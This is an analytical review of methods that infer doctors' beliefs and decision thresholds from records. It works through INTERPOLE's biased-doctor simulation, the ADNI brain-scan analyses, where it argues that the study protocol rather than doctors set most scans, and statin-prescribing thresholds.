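Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor, half of whose patients have a disease. At each step the doctor can test the patient again or declare the patient healthy or diseased. The test misses 40 per cent of diseased patients and wrongly flags 40 per cent of healthy ones. The doctor knows the false-alarm rate but believes that the test misses only 20 per cent of diseased patients. The doctor makes a diagnosis on reaching 90 per cent confidence. The researchers generated 1,000 patient records from this simulation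 and checked whether INTERPOLE and four other methods could infer the doctor's reasoning from them.

### Two readings of two negative results

A healthy patient tests negative 60 per cent of the time. The doctor thinks a diseased patient tests negative 20 per cent of the time, so each negative result multiplies the doctor's odds of health by 60/20, or 3. The odds start even, so after two negatives they are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a 90 per cent probability of health.

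In reality a diseased patient tests negative 40 per cent of the time, so each negative result should multiply the odds that the patient is healthy by only 1.5. After two negatives the odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 per cent. Suppose the doctor tests 1,000 people twice. Of the 500 healthy ones, 180 test negative both times. The doctor expects 20 of the 500 diseased patients to do the same, but 80 do. So the doctor thinks that 180 out of 200 such patients are healthy, when the true figure is 180 out of 260.

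The doctor tends to stop after two negatives and declare the patient healthy. (On the published settings, the doctor's belief at that point falls exactly on the threshold, so INTERPOLE's action rule makes stopping and testing again equally likely. After one negative the doctor rarely stops, and after three usually does.) To work out the threshold from these decisions, a researcher has to decide how sure the doctor was that the patient was healthy. The threshold comes out at 90 per cent if the researcher uses the doctor's own view of the test, but at 69 per cent if the researcher uses the test's true error rate.

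### What the methods found

INTERPOLE estimated the threshold at about 90 per cent. The more cautious two-stage method from the previous section, which fits the test results before the decisions, estimated it at about 70 per cent. Both methods use the same action rule, so the difference comes from the beliefs that each attributes to the doctor.

Hüyük and colleagues also measured how far each method's beliefs and action probabilities were from the simulated doctor's, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table gives the divergence in thousandths, along with each method's error in predicting when the doctor stops.

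| Method | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |
| Test first, then boundaries | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| Test first, then rewards | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| Test and rewards together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| Behavioural cloning | none | 191.8 | 2.22 |

Behavioural cloning, which produces no beliefs to compare, predicted the stopping time about as well as INTERPOLE did, but its action probabilities were the furthest from the doctor's. Good predictions of when a doctor stops are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the doctor's policy correctly. The method that fitted the test and the rewards together was at a disadvantage against INTERPOLE because it drew its candidate error rates from the range that the test results supported. The doctor's decisions therefore had little chance to move it towards the doctor's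 mistaken view.

The methods that started from the true test also predicted stopping times less well than INTERPOLE. This suggests that the doctor's mistake has some detectable effect on the decisions, which can be seen when a patient's results are mixed. The doctor thinks a positive result is twice as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one (80 per cent against 40), so a positive halves the odds of health while a negative triples them. If a patient tests negative, then positive, then negative, the doctor's odds of health are 3 × 3 ÷ 2, or 4.5 to 1. That is an 82 per cent chance of being healthy, compared with 75 per cent for a patient with a single negative. With the true error rates, the positive cancels one of the negatives, and both patients have a 60 per cent chance of being healthy.

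A doctor who judged the test correctly would treat those two patients alike, but the simulated doctor is more willing to declare the patient with three results healthy. About 120 in every 1,000 patients produce that sequence if the doctor keeps testing, and other mixed sequences provide similar information. The threshold in BIAS seems to be identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value, but only because of some strong assumptions.

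### What the simulation supplied

The most important assumption was that INTERPOLE's model had the right form. The simulated doctor updated beliefs by Bayes' rule and chose actions by how far those beliefs were from each action's mean vector, as INTERPOLE assumes. Hüyük and colleagues also gave the program the transition probabilities (patients neither recover nor fall ill during testing), the inverse temperature and the doctor's starting belief.

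The paper supplied the starting belief because it trades off against the test's assumed accuracy. A doctor who knows that the test misses 40 per cent of cases, but who begins by thinking that 80 per cent of patients are healthy, has starting odds of 4 to 1. Two negatives raise them to 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, which is again 9 to 1. This doctor also reaches 90 per cent after two negatives, without overrating the test. Other patients could in principle separate this doctor from the one in BIAS, since the two doctors' beliefs differ before the first test and after one negative, but the fitting procedure evidently had trouble doing so.

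Assuming the wrong inverse temperature, which sets how consistently the doctor keeps to the boundary, probably matters less. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in inverse reinforcement learning, this mistake multiplies the recovered rewards by a constant. The ratio of harm to benefit doesn't change, so neither does the optimal threshold.

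A further difficulty is that INTERPOLE uses one set of error rates for both the test results and the doctor's beliefs. In BIAS, the results pull the estimated miss rate towards 40 per cent and the decisions pull it towards 20. The decisions had more influence, but the method doesn't guarantee this in other data, for example where doctors order many tests and make few revealing choices. INTERPOLE's belief mismatch was 3.8 in BIAS and 0.6 in a companion simulation where the doctor judged the test correctly. The difference may reflect the pull of the test results. The two-stage method had a mismatch of 42.7 in the companion simulation, with a very wide margin of 34.0, so the doctor's bias probably doesn't account for all of that method's mismatch in BIAS.

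A hospital record provides much less information than a simulation. Doctors don't usually write down how likely they thought the disease was before the first test, and patients get better or worse between visits. The doctor may also have acted on something that was never recorded, such as how the patient looked when walking in. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research that infers travellers' goals from the routes they take, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs, the constraints on them, or how they came to be in the data. There are also no known correct answers for real doctors to compare the results with, and Hüyük and colleagues couldn't calculate either kind of mismatch for the real patients in their paper.

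More records wouldn't help the two-stage method, because they would bring its estimate of the test closer to the truth and so fix its threshold more firmly at 69 per cent. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly separates two terms in the error of rewards learned from people's comparisons, one from errors in the modelled beliefs and one from the limited sample.

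The figure of 69 per cent is still useful, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't behave as the model assumes, the reward it recovers remains well defined but need not be their own. Similarly, 69 per cent isn't the doctor's own threshold, but it is the proportion of patients declared healthy after exactly two negatives who are in fact healthy. The other 31 per cent have the disease. A panel worried about missed cases would want that number more than the doctor's 90 per cent confidence, while a panel trying to find out what doctors mean by "confident" would want the 90.

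### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, using different vocabulary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their methods with those of machine learning. Both fields try to infer from behaviour what people want, what they believe will follow from each action, and how much they care about the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with two states and three actions has 17 such unknowns, while perfect knowledge of the behaviour supplies only 4 numbers.

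Some of the rewards this freedom allows look silly. If a doctor orders a test for 90 per cent of patients in a given state, a researcher can set the reward for ordering it to the logarithm of 0.9, and do the same for every other action. The doctor then wants, more or less, to behave as the records show, so the reward fits perfectly but does not explain the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that, without further structure, many different rewards fit the same behaviour, however rich the data. Jarrett and colleagues, whose framework came from the same research group as INTERPOLE, leave open how far such problems are identifiable.

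Economists most often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the beliefs from outcomes and needs to infer only the goals. The two-stage method makes this assumption, which is why it gives 69 per cent in BIAS.

The opposite approach is to treat the goals as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that did this with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can assign a reward of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. With some restrictions on the beliefs, they can then infer how the player thinks each direction of serve affects the chance of winning. Medicine rarely has such a simple measure of success. If researchers knew how doctors weighed a missed case against a false alarm, they would have little need to estimate the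 threshold.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) has the same circular problem. It studies people who choose how much attention to pay before deciding, and shows that their decisions can in principle reveal even mistaken prior beliefs. But this works once the researcher has recovered all of their payoffs. In the benchmark case, a researcher who doesn't know the beliefs can recover only certain features of one part of the payoffs.

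Two policies can sometimes be compared even when the decision-maker's reward can't be identified. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the logarithm of the probability of each choice gives the correct difference in value between two policies, as judged by the decision-maker's own goals, even though it doesn't show what those goals are. A hospital could in theory compare two testing rules this way without knowing exactly what its doctors value. However, the proof assumes that the doctors choose nearly optimally given how patients really respond, so it wouldn't cover the doctor in BIAS.

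### Separating what people want from their mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops the assumption that people act nearly optimally. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes all of the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

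For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. It can ignore the reward and output the policy. So even an observer who knows what a doctor would do in every possible situation can't rule out any goal. Watching somebody in enough different environments can resolve the more familiar kind of ambiguity, but not necessarily this one, because the planner can be wrong in any environment.

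Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not reliably rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that some absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible. One describes a doctor who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another describes a doctor who wants only to do whatever the records show, and does it perfectly. The program for each is barely longer than the program for the policy alone.

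A stranger case comes from taking the true description of a doctor and reversing both the goal and the ability to achieve it. This doctor wants sick people sent home untreated, but consistently acts against that goal and so practises ordinary medicine. The program for this doctor is about as long as the program for the true one, so preferring simpler programs can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

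The claim that simplicity favours the absurd descriptions over the sensible one also requires the sensible one to be complicated, which is only a conjecture. The reasons given for it are plausible. A full account of somebody's biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

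They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to charm him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. In BIAS too, the goal and the belief can change together and leave the action unchanged. Both explanations in BIAS are sensible, so it is much harder to tell whether a doctor is cautious and overrates the test, or less cautious and judges it correctly, than to rule out a doctor who wants patients to suffer.

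### Assumptions, extra data and smaller claims

People can judge each other's goals, often with fair agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope the rest can be inferred from a few such assumptions and enough data.

INTERPOLE's normative assumption is that doctors may have the wrong probabilities but combine them by Bayes' rule. This assumption lets it infer a doctor's view of the test from decisions made after mixed results. But suppose a doctor knows the true error rates and discounts any result that goes against the diagnosis they already favour. After a negative, a positive and a negative, this doctor would discount only the positive, and so would also be readier to declare the patient healthy than after a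 single negative. INTERPOLE cannot represent this habit and would have to explain it, as far as it could, by a belief about the test. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the field's standard models of behaviour as misspecified in most applications, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that the inferred rewards can be very sensitive to such errors.

Even a researcher with the right model needs data that include some doubtful decisions. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studies experiments where people decide which of two sources a sample came from, and finds that if they never slip, a continuum of wrong beliefs fits the same best decision rule. If they sometimes slip, the rate of slips at each point shows how near they were to changing their minds, and a researcher can in principle recover their beliefs. In BIAS, a doctor who always stopped after two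 negatives and never after one would show only that the threshold was above 75 per cent and no higher than 90, on the doctor's own view of the test. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the same point about inferring from yes/no decisions how somebody weighs two kinds of error.

The most direct extra evidence would come from asking the doctor how likely a patient with two negatives is to be healthy. If the answer is 90 per cent, the two accounts in BIAS are no longer equally good. Doctors may find this question about a belief easier than naming a threshold. Some of the subjects in *Who is More Bayesian* reported probabilities instead of choosing, though the analysis still had to allow for errors in their calculations. *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests also using behaviour on tasks where the researcher already knows the goal. Doctors could diagnose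 invented patients for points, with a published penalty for each kind of mistake, and their choices would show how they interpret the test.

How long a doctor takes to decide may also help. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study people who choose between pairs of options, such as two answers from a language model. When people's preferences differ, their choices alone don't identify the average strength of preference. Choices and response times together do, even with one choice per person, because people in the paper's model decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The model assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Hospital systems record when a doctor places an order, but the delay after a test result depends on how busy the ward is as well as how hard the decision was.

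Hüyük and colleagues take the remaining option and claim only to describe how a doctor effectively behaves. This is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with BIAS, where they count 90 per cent as correct and 70 as incorrect because the simulated doctor had 90 in mind. If only effective behaviour mattered, the two-stage method's main fault would be that it predicts less accurately when the doctor stops.

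The smaller claim is enough as long as nothing changes. Suppose the hospital buys a better test that misses only 10 per cent of cases, with the same false-alarm rate, and the doctors know and believe these figures. One negative result now multiplies the odds that a patient is healthy by 6, which raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. A doctor with a threshold of 90 per cent will test again, while a doctor with a threshold of 69 per cent will send the patient home. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proposes that in such cases the researcher should work out every action consistent with what the agent might believe, instead of settling on one set of beliefs. Someone who knew only that the doctors used to stop after two negative results would have to list both testing again and sending the patient home.

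## Ordering brain scans for suspected dementia

Hüyük and colleagues also tried INTERPOLE on real patient data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that follows older people with and without memory problems. They modelled the decision at each visit whether to order an MRI scan of the brain. A scan is expensive, but it can show shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory that tends to shrink in Alzheimer's disease. If a guideline tells doctors to scan patients with "suspected" dementia, records of who had a scan might show how strongly doctors suspect dementia before they order one.

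The ADNI records are a poor source for this, mainly because the study's protocol set the dates of most scans in advance.

### What INTERPOLE found

The data set has 1,737 patients. Hüyük and colleagues dropped visits without a dementia rating and visits 12 months or more after the previous one. This left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits six months apart. The model has three states: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment (a decline that falls short of dementia) and dementia. At every visit the doctor had a dementia rating, based on interviews with the patient and someone who knows them well. After a scan, the doctor also had the volume of the hippocampus, which the researchers grouped as below average, average or above average.

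With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner, and the decision boundary is a line across the triangle. The estimated beliefs for a typical healthy patient stayed close to this line, and the patient had scans at about half of the visits. Another patient, whom the model estimated to be declining from mild impairment towards dementia, had a scan at every visit.

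Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted model to audit individual cases. They counted a diagnosis as late if the patient had no scan at a visit where a scan was the more likely action under the model, and a scan at a later visit raised the estimated belief in one diagnosis to at least 90 per cent. One patient had no scan at the first two visits and a decisive one at the third, so by this definition the doctor could have known the diagnosis 12 months earlier. About 106 patients, or 6.5 per cent, had late diagnoses.

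A scan counted as uninformative if it hardly changed the estimated belief and no other result could have changed it much either. The second condition excludes scans that happened to confirm what the doctor already thought but could have changed it. For example, the last of one patient's several scans seemed redundant but did not count as uninformative, because the dementia rating had suggested impairment and a different scan result would have changed the belief a lot. By this definition, 19 per cent of scans were uninformative. The share rose to 26 per cent among patients who had signs of impairment or dementia from their first visit, possibly because doctors watched them more closely. Late diagnoses were also more common in that group and in patients over 75, at 9.3 per cent in each.

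The figures for late diagnosis by sex seem inconsistent. In one table, 7.2 per cent of women and 6.0 per cent of men were diagnosed late. At those rates, women, who were 45 per cent of the patients, should make up about half of the late cases, but a second table puts them at 39 per cent. The two tables presumably measure different things, and I wouldn't rely on either.

### How much the model explains

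The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen visit with a scan a higher probability of a scan than a randomly chosen visit without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. INTERPOLE scored 0.60, so it ranked four pairs in ten the wrong way round. A recurrent neural network trained only to copy the decisions, with no requirement that its policy be readable, scored 0.61. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that making the policy readable reduced accuracy little or not at all. That is fair, but even the recurrent network was only slightly better than guessing, so there was very little accuracy to lose.

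This matters for the late diagnoses because the definition of a missed opportunity requires only that a scan was more likely than not. A visit where the model gave a 55 per cent chance of a scan therefore counts, even though 45 in 100 such patients would ordinarily not get one. With a model this weak, many of these cases may be ordinary variation.

The figure for uninformative scans has a different weakness. Hüyük and colleagues count a change in belief as small if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average. If these changes followed a bell curve, 31 per cent of scans would fall below that cut-off however useful scans were in general. The requirement about other possible results removes some of these, but the 19 per cent still depends heavily on a cut-off set relative to the other scans, not by whether a scan was worth its cost.

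### What nine clinicians thought

Hüyük and colleagues showed their results to nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China, without saying which method was their own. All nine preferred the triangle of beliefs to a table of the patient's visits and results. Seven preferred decision boundaries to reward functions as a way of showing the policy.

Each slide stated a hypothesis, and the researchers asked which picture expressed it most readily. Clinician 7 gave the answer they would have hoped for, writing "I really like the triangles", but also called the slide's hypothesis false. The hypothesis was that the MRI had made the diagnosis of mild impairment apparent. Clinician 7 thought that the patient's worsening dementia rating had made it apparent, and that a slight earlier decline had probably prompted the scan.

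According to the same clinician, a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the evidence) found MRI too inaccurate to recommend as an extra test for early dementia. International guidelines call for a scan to exclude other causes of the symptoms, such as those that need surgery. INTERPOLE cannot represent this reason because its only states are normal, mildly impaired and demented. A doctor who is certain that a patient has dementia may still want a scan in case the cause is a tumour, but the model places that doctor's belief in the dementia corner of the triangle, where a diagnostic scan would add no information.

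The objection also applies to the late diagnoses. The model receives the dementia rating and the scan result from a visit together, so a jump to 90 per cent certainty after a "decisive" scan may come largely from the rating.

Other comments were about the picture itself. Clinician 9 found the triangle the clearest of the three displays but thought it showed the least data. The triangle joins normal functioning directly to dementia, although patients usually pass through mild impairment on the way, and cognitive decline is a continuum. Clinician 1 couldn't tell how the researchers had calculated the dots.

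### Who decided on the scans

In ADNI's first phase, every participant was to have a standard MRI scan at fixed times, whether or not a doctor suspected dementia. ADNI's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) describes a "natural history non-treatment study" of 800 people at about 50 sites: 200 with normal cognition, 400 with mild impairment and 200 with mild Alzheimer's disease.

| Group at entry | Months at which the protocol called for a scan |
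|---|---|
| Normal | 0, 6, 12, 24, 36 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 0, 6, 12, 24 |

ADNI discouraged unscheduled visits, and a site that needed one had to discuss it with the study's leadership first.

The first-phase schedule included a scan with every in-person visit that had a dementia rating, except an optional extra visit at month 36 for people who entered with Alzheimer's disease. That visit came 12 months after the previous one, so the filter that Hüyük and colleagues applied would have removed it. The first-phase schedule therefore called for a scan at every routine visit left in the data.

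More than half of the 1,737 patients must have joined in later phases, which had different schedules. In an intermediate phase, ADNI had people come in at month 3 only for a scan and replaced the month 18 visit with a telephone call. For people who joined in the second main phase, ADNI (2012) planned scans at screening, three months later, at month 6 and then every year. In October 2013, ADNI dropped the 3-month and 6-month scans. Someone who joined after that could have a six-month visit without a scan only because the study had changed its plan.

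A missing scan in these records may reflect a change of protocol, a missed appointment, a participant's refusal, a scan that failed its quality check or a measurement that never reached the file. Doctors may have had some influence, for instance by excusing a frail patient, but these documents contain no instruction to order a scan when a doctor suspects dementia or to skip one otherwise. Doctors mostly didn't make the "decisions" in the data, so a decision boundary fitted to them doesn't measure how strongly a doctor must suspect dementia before ordering a scan.

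In the first phase, everyone was due a scan at both of the first two visits. For the patient who had no scan at either, a gap in the data or a later schedule is therefore a likelier explanation than a doctor's hesitation. ADNI may have scheduled the uninformative scans because one of its aims was to measure how fast the hippocampus shrinks, which takes repeated scans even in people whose diagnosis is settled. The first-phase protocol also lists what the diagnosing doctor should review, including the medical history, the dementia rating and the memory tests, but it doesn't mention the MRI. The study's procedure thus gives little support to modelling the doctor as someone who waits for a scan and then revises a belief.

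Hüyük and colleagues present the ADNI results as illustrations of what the method can do. The triangle and the audit still show the kind of output a hospital might get from its own records, but the percentages shouldn't be quoted as facts about how doctors diagnose dementia.

### Trees that carry the patient's history

Pace and colleagues ran POETREE, their tree-learning method, on nearly the same data, with 1,625 patients.

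The program grows the tree by splitting a leaf (an end point) into a new branch, adjusting only that part at first. When no further split improves the predictions, it adjusts the whole tree and cuts off any branch that patients rarely reach. On ADNI, the trees were a little over three levels deep. During training every branch is probabilistic, so each patient goes down all the paths to some degree, and the whole data set helps train even the lower branches.

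Each leaf outputs the probabilities of scanning and not scanning, a prediction of the patient's next results, and a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. At the next visit, the program feeds this list into the same tree, which shifts the cut-offs. In an invented example, a branch leads towards a scan when 4 × rating − 2 is above zero, where the dementia rating runs from 0 to 1, so the cut-off is 0.5. If the patient's history adds 1 to the sum, the cut-off falls to 0.25, and a milder rating is enough. A clinician therefore sees an ordinary tree at each visit, but its cut-offs depend on the patient's history.

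On ADNI, the tree ordered no further scans for a healthy patient with a normal rating and an average hippocampus unless signs of impairment appeared. For a patient with mild impairment and a small hippocampus, it kept ordering scans until the rating became severe. It ordered none for a patient who had dementia from the start. Pace and colleagues compare this with a published diagnostic pathway for people with mild impairment, in which investigations also stop once the diagnosis is confirmed. They take the resemblance as a sign that the method learned good practice.

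Given the protocol, I doubt that doctors following the pathway produced this pattern. People with severe dementia may instead have missed more of the scanning sessions, which took about 45 minutes each. When Pace and colleagues started the program from the published pathway instead of from scratch, training was faster and one measure of accuracy rose slightly, but the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.62.

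They also argue that INTERPOLE can't represent a policy of scanning mildly impaired patients but not healthy or demented ones, because that would need separate regions of the triangle. This seems wrong, because a straight line can separate the corner for mild impairment from the other two. INTERPOLE could have found such a boundary, although it didn't in their run.

POETREE also classed 6.7 per cent of patients as investigated late, which Pace and colleagues note is close to INTERPOLE's 6.5 per cent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods search the same records for a gap in scanning followed by a scan. If the gaps come from the schedule or from missed appointments, both methods will still find them.

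Five practising UK physicians rated how well they could understand each model, out of ten. POETREE got 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and the black-box network 0.3. The physicians described POETREE's flow chart as closest to how they work, eliminating possible diagnoses one by one, though the list of numbers that carries the history remained hard to interpret. A plain tree that ignored history got the highest score, 9.3, but its area under the curve was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Doctors' preference for trees can help in choosing how to present a policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy is right.

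### Letting the rule change with the patient

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single rule for everyone with one that depends on the patient's history. A neural network reads the history and outputs a set of weights, which a logistic regression applies to the current results to give the probability of a scan. The neural network is a black box, but the regression is simple enough to read for any given patient and visit. Because the weights depend on the history, the point at which a scan has a 50 per cent probability can differ between patients and between visits.

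The method scored 0.72 on ADNI, matching black-box networks trained on the same data. Adding the patient's age and sex raised the score to 0.76. The results in the table come from three papers with slightly different samples.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree, no history | 0.53 | Pace and colleagues |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | Hüyük and colleagues |
| INTERPOLE, run again | 0.44 | Pace and colleagues |
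| POETREE, as trained | 0.62 | Pace and colleagues |
| POETREE, simplified for reading | 0.59 | Pace and colleagues |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.66 | Deuschel and colleagues |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | 0.72 | Deuschel and colleagues |
| The same, with age and sex | 0.76 | Deuschel and colleagues |

An ordinary logistic regression predicted doctors' decisions better than INTERPOLE and POETREE did. When a second team ran INTERPOLE on almost the same patients, it did worse than guessing. A boundary or a tree from a model that predicts this poorly can't be a good description of what doctors do, however easy it is to read.

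Deuschel and colleagues also had doubts about the task, because the data contain only a few coarse measurements and doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease with something like a checklist, which may leave little variation between doctors to explain. They also fitted a separate rule for each combination of measurements at each visit, and this crude method scored 0.71. Its success would make sense if the scans followed the protocol, because on a fixed schedule the visit number should be one of the best predictors of a scan. None of the three papers tested this explanation.

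The method's other data set is better suited to the purpose because the doctors in it actually made the decisions. It covers whether to give antibiotics to 4,195 intensive care patients. Contextualized Policy Recovery scored 0.82, against 0.68 for POETREE and 0.57 for logistic regression. The most important factor was whether the patient had received antibiotics the day before. For patients already on them, temperature influenced the decision differently, and high creatinine, which can be a sign of failing kidneys, made doctors less likely to continue. If the temperature finding is right, a single cut-off for "fever" would misdescribe these doctors' decisions, since they interpret the same temperature differently before and during treatment.

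Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, though. Deuschel and colleagues note that medical protocols rarely suggest a course shorter than five days. Once a doctor has started a course, the next few decisions mostly carry out the first one, so a model can predict them well without learning why the doctor started it.

### What came after

These methods date from 2021 to 2024, and later work has raised doubts about whether they need to be so complex. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, compares ways of representing a patient's history across four areas of medicine, including Alzheimer's disease and sepsis. Interpretable models performed about as well as black boxes when given the latest results and a few hand-made summaries of the patient's history. A hospital that wants to study its own doctors' decisions may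 therefore not need a recurrent tree or a neural network that generates regressions.

The thesis also presents methods for handling missing values that use which values are missing as information about how the data were produced. Those methods would have been a good place to start with the ADNI data. Another part of the thesis uses a model of current practice to find where a proposed policy would differ from what doctors do now.

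*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) goes further and argues that helping doctors think can do more good than building models "to (naïvely) mimic and improve upon their actions". One suggestion is software that helps a doctor imagine how a case might develop. Its main example is sepsis, where doctors struggle to make the best decision consistently, so a model that imitated their decisions would also reproduce their mistakes.

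### Whether doctors have a threshold at all

All the methods that estimate a revealed threshold assume that a doctor's decision depends on something like a probability. *How Clinicians Think and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) disputes this assumption. They observe that most clinical AI produces a label or a risk score, while clinical reasoning is sequential and done under time pressure. They argue that doctors check a few cues in order.

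The two accounts differ in whether one piece of evidence can make up for another. For a doctor who uses a risk threshold, five mild warning signs can add up to the same risk as one serious sign and lead to the same action. A doctor who checks cues in order looks at the most important one first and may act on it without checking the rest, so the five mild signs might never affect the decision.

Fitting a curve to the records can't show whether a doctor is applying a probability threshold or following a simpler rule. Suppose a doctor scans every confused patient who has had a recent head injury and nobody else. A risk calculator for bleeding in the brain also counts age and blood-thinning drugs, so it gives some of the injured patients a low risk and some of the others a high one. If a quarter of the patients at 4 per cent risk have had a head injury, half of those at 8 per cent and three quarters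 of those at 12 per cent, the share scanned follows an S-shaped curve that crosses 50 per cent at a risk of 8 per cent, even though the doctor has never thought about any probability.

Other recent work describes doctors similarly but doesn't settle the matter. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) models clinicians as diagnosing at once when certain critical symptoms are present and gathering more evidence otherwise, but this is an assumption rather than an observation of doctors. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes experts as switching between quick recognition and slower analysis. For example, an emergency physician who recognises a certain kind of heart attack acts without deliberating. On this view, a doctor might weigh probabilities only in difficult cases, and a threshold would describe only those cases.

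However, the Dutch rheumatologists who explained how they stop a biologic drug did talk about the chance of a flare and how much risk they would accept, which is close to the threshold account. Hüyük and colleagues also claim only that doctors behave as if they had beliefs and boundaries, not that they calculate anything. But the head-injury example is a problem for this weaker claim too. If the hospital began to see older patients with no injuries, the calculator would give higher risks and the fitted curve would predict more scans, while the doctor would order none.

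Researchers could test the two accounts by comparing patients who have the same calculated risk but different signs. If doctors scan patients with one serious sign much more often than patients with several mild ones, a threshold on the calculated risk doesn't describe their decisions, although they may just weigh the signs differently from the calculator. Invented cases would make the comparison cleaner, because researchers could control the signs and ask each doctor for a probability as well as a decision. If a doctor gives both patients the same probability but scans only one, the guideline panel would do better to replace "suspected" with a short list of signs than with a percentage.

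## Statin prescribing and the choice between two thresholds

Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to healthy people to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. People at higher risk can benefit more, so a risk threshold is a natural way to decide who should take one. Prescribing records are also a better source than the brain scans were, because doctors and patients make the decisions themselves instead of following a study protocol.

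In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) studied 4,705 adults who had a cholesterol test in primary care at Stanford Medicine between 2009 and 2013. They excluded people with diabetes or existing artery disease, since doctors decide on statins for them without calculating a risk. They calculated each patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations. Doctors prescribed a statin within 180 days of the test to 1,045 patients, or 22.2 per cent. The median risk was 6.1 per cent among these patients and 2.4 per cent among the rest.

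The doctors weren't working from these figures. The calculator came out in 2013, and the earlier guideline set targets for cholesterol. Patel and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, because a hospital could compare a new risk score with existing practice before anyone uses the score.

### One curve, two thresholds

Patel and colleagues fitted two S-shaped curves to the prescriptions. In one, the log-odds of treatment rise in a straight line with risk. In the other, they rise with the logarithm of risk, so a move from 2 to 4 per cent raises them as much as a move from 10 to 20. To choose between the curves, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a prescription, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and the logarithmic curve scored 0.159 against 0.165 for the other. Neither fits very well. Predicting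 a 22.2 per cent chance of treatment for every patient would score 0.173, so the better curve reduces the error by only about 8 per cent.

Patel and colleagues then took two thresholds from the log curve. The first, a risk of 23.0 per cent, is where the curve reaches a 50 per cent probability of treatment. They interpret it as the risk at which clinicians are indifferent between treating and not treating. The second, a risk of 3.6 per cent, is where the curve reaches the cohort's overall treatment rate of 22.2 per cent. They acknowledge that the second threshold has no interpretation in decision theory, but they think it a useful marker of where treatment becomes more likely than average.

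They don't publish the curve's coefficients, but the two thresholds are enough to rebuild it:

log-odds of treatment ≈ 0.68 × ln(risk ÷ 23).

The same reconstruction works for the straight-line curve, whose thresholds were 20.7 and 5.9 per cent, and for a later group of patients described below. The percentages in the table were reconstructed this way and don't appear in the paper.

| Ten-year risk | Share treated, 2009–2013, log curve | Share treated, 2009–2013, straight-line curve | Share treated, after 2013, log curve |
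|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 16% | 9% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| 7.5% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| 20% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

Doubling a patient's risk multiplies the odds of a prescription by only 1.6. Because the odds rise so slowly with risk, the threshold depends almost entirely on which treatment rate the researcher uses to define it.

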